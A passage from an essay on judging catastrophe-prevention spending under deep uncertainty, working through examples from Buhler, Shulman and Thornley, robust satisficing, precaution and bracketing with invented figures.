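- Cutting a nuclear arsenal leaves a country less able to retaliate, which may tempt an enemy to strike first.
- Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous, in order to prepare defences, may cause a laboratory outbreak or help someone build a weapon.
- A careful company that races to build advanced AI before its careless rivals may bring the technology about before anyone knows how to make it safe.
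- Publicising a neglected danger may give malicious people the idea.

He finds it surprisingly hard to think of "no regrets" actions that avoid this problem. Even subsidies for wind and solar power, if they exclude nuclear power, may cut emissions quickly at first but make the rest very expensive to eliminate.

These examples show that well-meant efforts can backfire, but not how often they do. To support Friederich's claim that such efforts are "prone to backfiring", we would need a count of successes and failures, which nobody has made. Some programmes look safer than others. Ines's filters, monitoring and stockpiles don't require anyone to create a dangerous germ. They could still do harm, for instance by making a government with well-protected citizens more willing to use biological weapons, but that seems less likely than a leak from a laboratory that makes germs deadlier.

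Evidence can help with some of these comparisons. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, looked into four ways that free malaria nets might do harm: mosquitoes becoming resistant to insecticide, damage to local net sellers, unequal treatment within communities, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. Researchers could measure whether people in buildings with clean-air systems catch fewer infections, but not whether those systems make extinction less likely, so Ines would have to extrapolate from the infection results.

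### From a certain button to ordinary lobbying

Perhaps some actions are so clearly helpful that these doubts don't matter. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, looks for the point where that stops being true. In this short story, passengers ride towards a country whose inhabitants have beliefs about how to do good impartially that are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. They want to get off as late as possible before the border, but nobody knows where the border is. The stops are choices, and each is a little less clear than the one before:

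1. Don't press a button that is certain to make humanity vanish.
2. Stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity.
3. Stop a group of the world's best bioengineers from releasing a pandemic meant to kill everyone.
4. Stop the leaders of all the nuclear powers from trying to wipe out humanity together.
5. Stop an American president from trying to do it alone.
6. Stop that president from launching a nuclear first strike on Russia.
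7. Persuade the American government not to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
8. Persuade it to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.
9. Try to persuade it to take the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons more seriously.

The first stop assumes that extinction would be bad, so anyone who suspends judgment about that, as the third adviser does, never boards the train. The later stops concern only implementation. Tony, an experienced passenger, has doubts about the sixth and seventh stops and has never gone as far as the eighth. The ninth is tentatively marked as the first choice that matters in the real world.

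Tony's main worry is the "Smokey Bear effect", named after the mascot of an American campaign against forest fires. Putting out every small fire can let fuel build up and make a later fire worse. Similarly, surviving an attempt to destroy humanity might make people better at preventing the next one.

Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of dying out later if nobody attacks it, and survivors of an attack would be careful enough to cut that to 5 per cent. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone raises the total chance of extinction to 90.5 per cent, so stopping it reduces the risk. If the attack has only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the total is about 6 per cent, so stopping it would raise the risk to 10 per cent. Stopping the attack makes no difference to the risk of extinction when its chance of killing everyone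 is a little over 5 per cent. There would still be an overwhelming reason to stop a nuclear war, because it would kill an enormous number of people.

Survivors don't always learn much from a catastrophe, though. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that American funding for preventing pandemics hardly increased after COVID-19. Survivors of something worse might also be poorer, more frightened and more warlike. If their later chance of extinction rose to 15 per cent, stopping the attack would help no matter how likely the attack was to succeed.

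Lobbying adds further uncertainties. Funding nuclear safety could draw attention away from AI, rival governments could see the new policy as a threat, and an American government more worried about nuclear war might become more willing to retaliate.

A reader objected that the early cases are clear only because Buhler specifies the consequences in advance. If the button only had a label warning of a catastrophe, and the label might be wrong, the case would no longer be clear. Buhler answered with the second stop, where the AI might fail but is likely enough to succeed. That answer is reasonable, although the reader found the second stop much less clear, and it still relies on assuming that extinction would be bad.

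Buhler says the story doesn't identify any real choice that escapes the problem. But it does challenge the claim that every real choice lies beyond the border, because anyone who makes that claim needs a reason for drawing the line there. Even if the border is vague, some cases can fall clearly on one side of it, just as a single grain clearly isn't a heap. Buying filters probably belongs before the ninth stop, since a government can buy them without first persuading another government, but it may still lie beyond the border.

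### One programme judged in three ways

The judgments involved are easier to separate with a simpler programme than Ines's. Suppose it costs 100 billion dollars and cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8.2 billion people, nearly everyone alive, by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of deaths averted is 8.2 million (8.2 billion × 0.001), at about 12,200 dollars each. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the programme would not affect whether the catastrophe happens.

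| Basis | What counts | Main judgment calls |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Their deaths, health and money | How much the programme cuts the risk; whose lives the government should count; whether a small chance of saving billions is worth as much as surely saving the expected number |
| Humanity's survival | Whether the species lasts | How much the programme cuts the risk of extinction; whether survivors would recover; what else to give up |
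| All consequences for everyone | Every being affected, at any time | All the factual questions above; whether a long future would be good; what might replace us; how to allow for effects nobody has thought of |

On the first basis, Ines and Paul have no reason to disagree about the far future. They can compare 12,200 dollars with the cost of other ways to save a life. Malaria nets save one for a few thousand dollars, so a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive should buy nets first, as long as people still need them. For a government that counts only its own citizens, the programme costs more per death averted. In a country of 330 million people, it averts 330,000 expected deaths at about 303,000 dollars each. In a country of ten million, it averts 10,000 at ten million dollars each, so a small country would probably want others to share the cost.

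The answer also depends heavily on the estimated cut in risk. If the true figure is 0.01 points, each expected death averted costs about 122,000 dollars, and if the programme backfires, it causes deaths. The 0.1 points therefore has to be a net figure that accounts for the chance of backfiring. For example, a programme with a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.2 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 0.05 points would reduce it by 0.1 points on average.

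On the second basis, the number of deaths doesn't count, but whether a few million people survive matters a great deal. If half of these catastrophes would leave enough people to rebuild, the programme cuts the chance of extinction by only 0.05 points. The choice of basis can also change which dangers take priority. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that a full-scale nuclear war has about a 5 per cent chance of happening this century, but that nuclear war has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Someone protecting people now alive therefore has more reason to concentrate on nuclear war than someone who cares only about the species.

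Bunkers are the opposite case, because a refuge for a few thousand people would save hardly anyone now alive, but its occupants might rebuild afterwards. Ines would value it highly. Paul would object to it more than to almost any other safety measure, because it does little except keep the species going.

The third basis includes the 8.2 million expected deaths, but they are a small part of a total that nobody can estimate. Ines's judgment calls favour the programme, and Paul's count against it. The third adviser accepts the unawareness argument and says that, on this basis, neither approving nor rejecting the programme is better.

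### A case that doesn't need the far future

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can use the first basis and still do much more to prevent catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, they calculate that the chance of such a catastrophe is at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

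They then cost a set of measures for the American government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect all this to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe that kills five billion gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
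2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is 7 million dollars, which makes the benefit about 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and each year's delay reduces its value at a rate of 7 per cent, it is worth 646 billion dollars today.

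The benefit exceeds the cost even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures and counted only American lives. They calculate that about 80 per cent of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, would go to Americans already alive. Their best guess is that the measures would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also used the department's main value of 11.8 million dollars per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

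This is a strong argument, and its weakest part is the estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. But nobody can count such worlds, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about how their nuclear proposals would work out. On their most cautious figures, the measures need to cut the risk by about 0.06 points to be worth the money. A sceptic who thinks 0.02 points is more realistic would reject the package even with the more generous value of a life and the 3 per cent discount rate.

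Shulman and Thornley's argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure because it rests on past events, though only a few of them. COVID-19 cost the United States about 16 trillion dollars by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

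Ines's programme costs 10 billion dollars a year. For a country with as much to lose as the United States, it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another COVID-19 by about a sixteenth. Hospitals might still be a better use of the money, but a finance minister could support both, perhaps without needing to consider the year 5000.

Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists should want governments to reason this way. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back new medicines to reduce risk by tiny amounts. Voters would soon remove it. The extra spending would also achieve less and less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ spreads and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1 per cent.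 Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the second removes only another quarter of a point.

This scheme still counts intuitions about the far future, but as citizens' preferences. If Americans were each willing to pay 5 dollars a year to help humanity survive, the government could spend 1.65 billion dollars a year on refuges. It wouldn't have to claim that voters are right about the next five thousand years, just as it doesn't have to prove that wilderness is valuable before paying for a national park. But the scheme also counts Paul's preferences, and if enough voters shared his view, it would weigh against the refuges.

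### Robust satisficing

Some planners try not to rely on best guesses at all. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

Suppose a planner is considering ten possible futures. A bold plan does 100 units of good in five of them and 20 units of harm in the other five. A modest plan does 20 units of good in nine and 5 units of harm in one. If the futures are equally likely, the bold plan does more good on average, 40 units against 17.5. But if 10 units is good enough, the modest plan succeeds in nine futures and the bold plan in only five, so robust satisficing favours the modest plan.

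Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have developed computer methods for comparing policies in this way. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a climate policy study, co-written by Lempert, that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better than the tax alone when there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and a moderate chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions. This finding is useful to a government that doesn't know which assumptions are correct.

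The main objection is that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities. Suppose that, out of ten futures, the modest plan succeeds in nine and the bold plan succeeds in five, including the one where the modest plan fails. If the planner divides that one future into ten slightly different versions, there are now nineteen futures, and the bold plan succeeds in fourteen of them while the modest plan still succeeds in nine. The recommendation switches to the bold plan even though nothing in the world has changed. To avoid this, the planner has to decide how much weight each future deserves, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

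Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial answer. Planners can count reasonable ways of assigning probabilities instead of counting futures. If no single way is the correct one, a count of them isn't a probability that one is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, and they admit it doesn't help when planners count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

It is also unclear why planners should aim for "good enough" rather than "best". Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reason by comparing the choice to an election. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want a carbon tax and 60 per cent want a tax with subsidies. If the ballot offers two versions of the second policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, so that the tax without subsidies wins. Letting people vote for every policy they find acceptable avoids this. Similarly, counting the assumptions on which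 a plan is acceptable, rather than those on which it is best, keeps similar plans from splitting support.

Robust satisficing still depends on intuition. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has observed how decisions made this way turn out over the very long run, so the method's appeal for such decisions has to rest largely on intuitions about how to choose. Someone also has to decide what counts as good enough. If the threshold in the example were 30 units instead of 10, the bold plan would win. Ines and Paul could probably agree on a target such as keeping hospitals open through a severe pandemic, and then test plans against it. They couldn't test plans against "a good future in the year 5000", because they would disagree about which futures count as good.

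### Precaution

A government could instead take a precautionary approach and concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome. One precise version of this rule is to find each option's lowest expected value across all reasonable sets of probabilities, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. In the earlier example, Ines's programme is worth between −40 and +60 and rejecting it is worth 0, so a government following this rule would reject it because −40 is lower than 0.

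But rejecting the programme may not be safe. If going without it could be worth anything from −70 to +20, approving it is the precautionary choice. The main objection to precaution as a general policy is that inaction can also lead to disaster, so the advice depends on which disasters people think to include. A strict duty never to risk serious harm is even less helpful. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that such a duty could forbid nearly every action, since almost anything a person does may have terrible distant effects.

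The precautionary rule also judges each policy only by its lowest estimate. Suppose one policy is worth +1,000 on ninety-nine reasonable views and −41 on the hundredth, and another is worth −40 on all of them. Under this rule, the second policy is better, which is hard to believe.

Precaution makes more sense as a way to decide what to investigate. If people dread a proposal to strengthen viruses in a laboratory, their dread is a reason to look for ways the work could go wrong. By the same reasoning as with smoke detectors, a million-dollar inquiry that would prevent a ten-billion-dollar accident is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above one in 10,000.

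Vetoing a project needs more support than examining it, because a veto can do far more harm. Very cautious rules might delay a cure for a disease that is killing people now. A veto is easiest to defend when the possible harm is permanent and there is another way to reach the same goal. For example, a government that wants protection against new diseases can refuse to fund the virus research and buy better ventilation instead. Without such an alternative, dread alone shouldn't justify a veto, since the people who would die without the research also count.

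### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Bracketing means setting aside the effects that people can't assess and deciding based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a donor choosing between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. In their example, the nets do 10 units of good by saving one child's life, and the wish does 1 unit for a different child. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent if the donor buys the nets, because saving lives might increase the population.

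The nets are then worth between −60 and +15 in total and the wish is worth +6, so neither is better overall. The difficulty comes entirely from future generations. If we set them aside, the nets are worth 10 units and the wish is worth 1, so the donor should buy the nets.

Kollin and colleagues consider two ways of doing this. The first looks at each person separately and sets aside anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead to choosing a much worse option. Suppose option A gives Anna 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Cara, but nobody knows which. Option B gives Anna nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara would have missed out under A. It is unclear which option is better for Ben, and likewise for Cara, so the first method considers only Anna and chooses A, even though B is certain to do 20 units of good and A only 11. The second method avoids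 this mistake by looking for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so it chooses B.

A deeper problem is that both methods can rank options in a circle. Suppose three health programmes, X, Y and Z, do 2, 1 and 0 units of measurable good today. Nobody can say what X will do for later generations, but Z will definitely do 3 units more for them than X. The effects of Y on later generations can't be compared with those of X or Z.

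- X beats Y, because only today's effects count and 2 is more than 1.
- Y beats Z, because only today's effects count and 1 is more than 0.
- Z beats X, because all the effects count, and Z's 3 extra units later outweigh the 2 it loses today.

Someone who starts with X might pay a small fee to switch to Z, another to switch to Y and a third to switch back to X, ending up with the original programme and less money. Kollin and colleagues say people should judge whole plans, first ruling out any that would lead to a clearly worse result, such as X minus three fees. This stops the losses, but they aren't confident it is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. They suspect it may go wrong when people could first gather information that would change which effects they can assess.

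It may also be hard to set aside the right effects. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni, who helped to develop bracketing, doubts that its best-supported versions will guide action. Malaria nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody can tell whether the gains outweigh the losses. If the effect on each person is clear when taken separately, the version of bracketing that looks at one person at a time has no reason to leave these people out, and the donor again can't tell what to do. Dividing the future into whole generations avoids the problem in Kollin and colleagues' example, but that choice needs its own defence.

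If bracketing works, it mostly favours near-term projects, because their effects are usually easier to assess. For the pandemic programme, it sets aside the value of humanity's next five thousand years, along with Ines's hopes and Paul's fears about it. That leaves the people the government can help now, and the two advisers have agreed that hospitals would help more of them for the money.

An intuition about the far future could then only break a tie. Suppose two designs for a pandemic programme cost the same and would save the same number of lives, but one also stores seeds and technical manuals for any survivors of a worse disaster. The government could reasonably pick that design because most people like the idea of humanity carrying on. If the other design would save even a few more lives, that intuition would no longer justify the choice.
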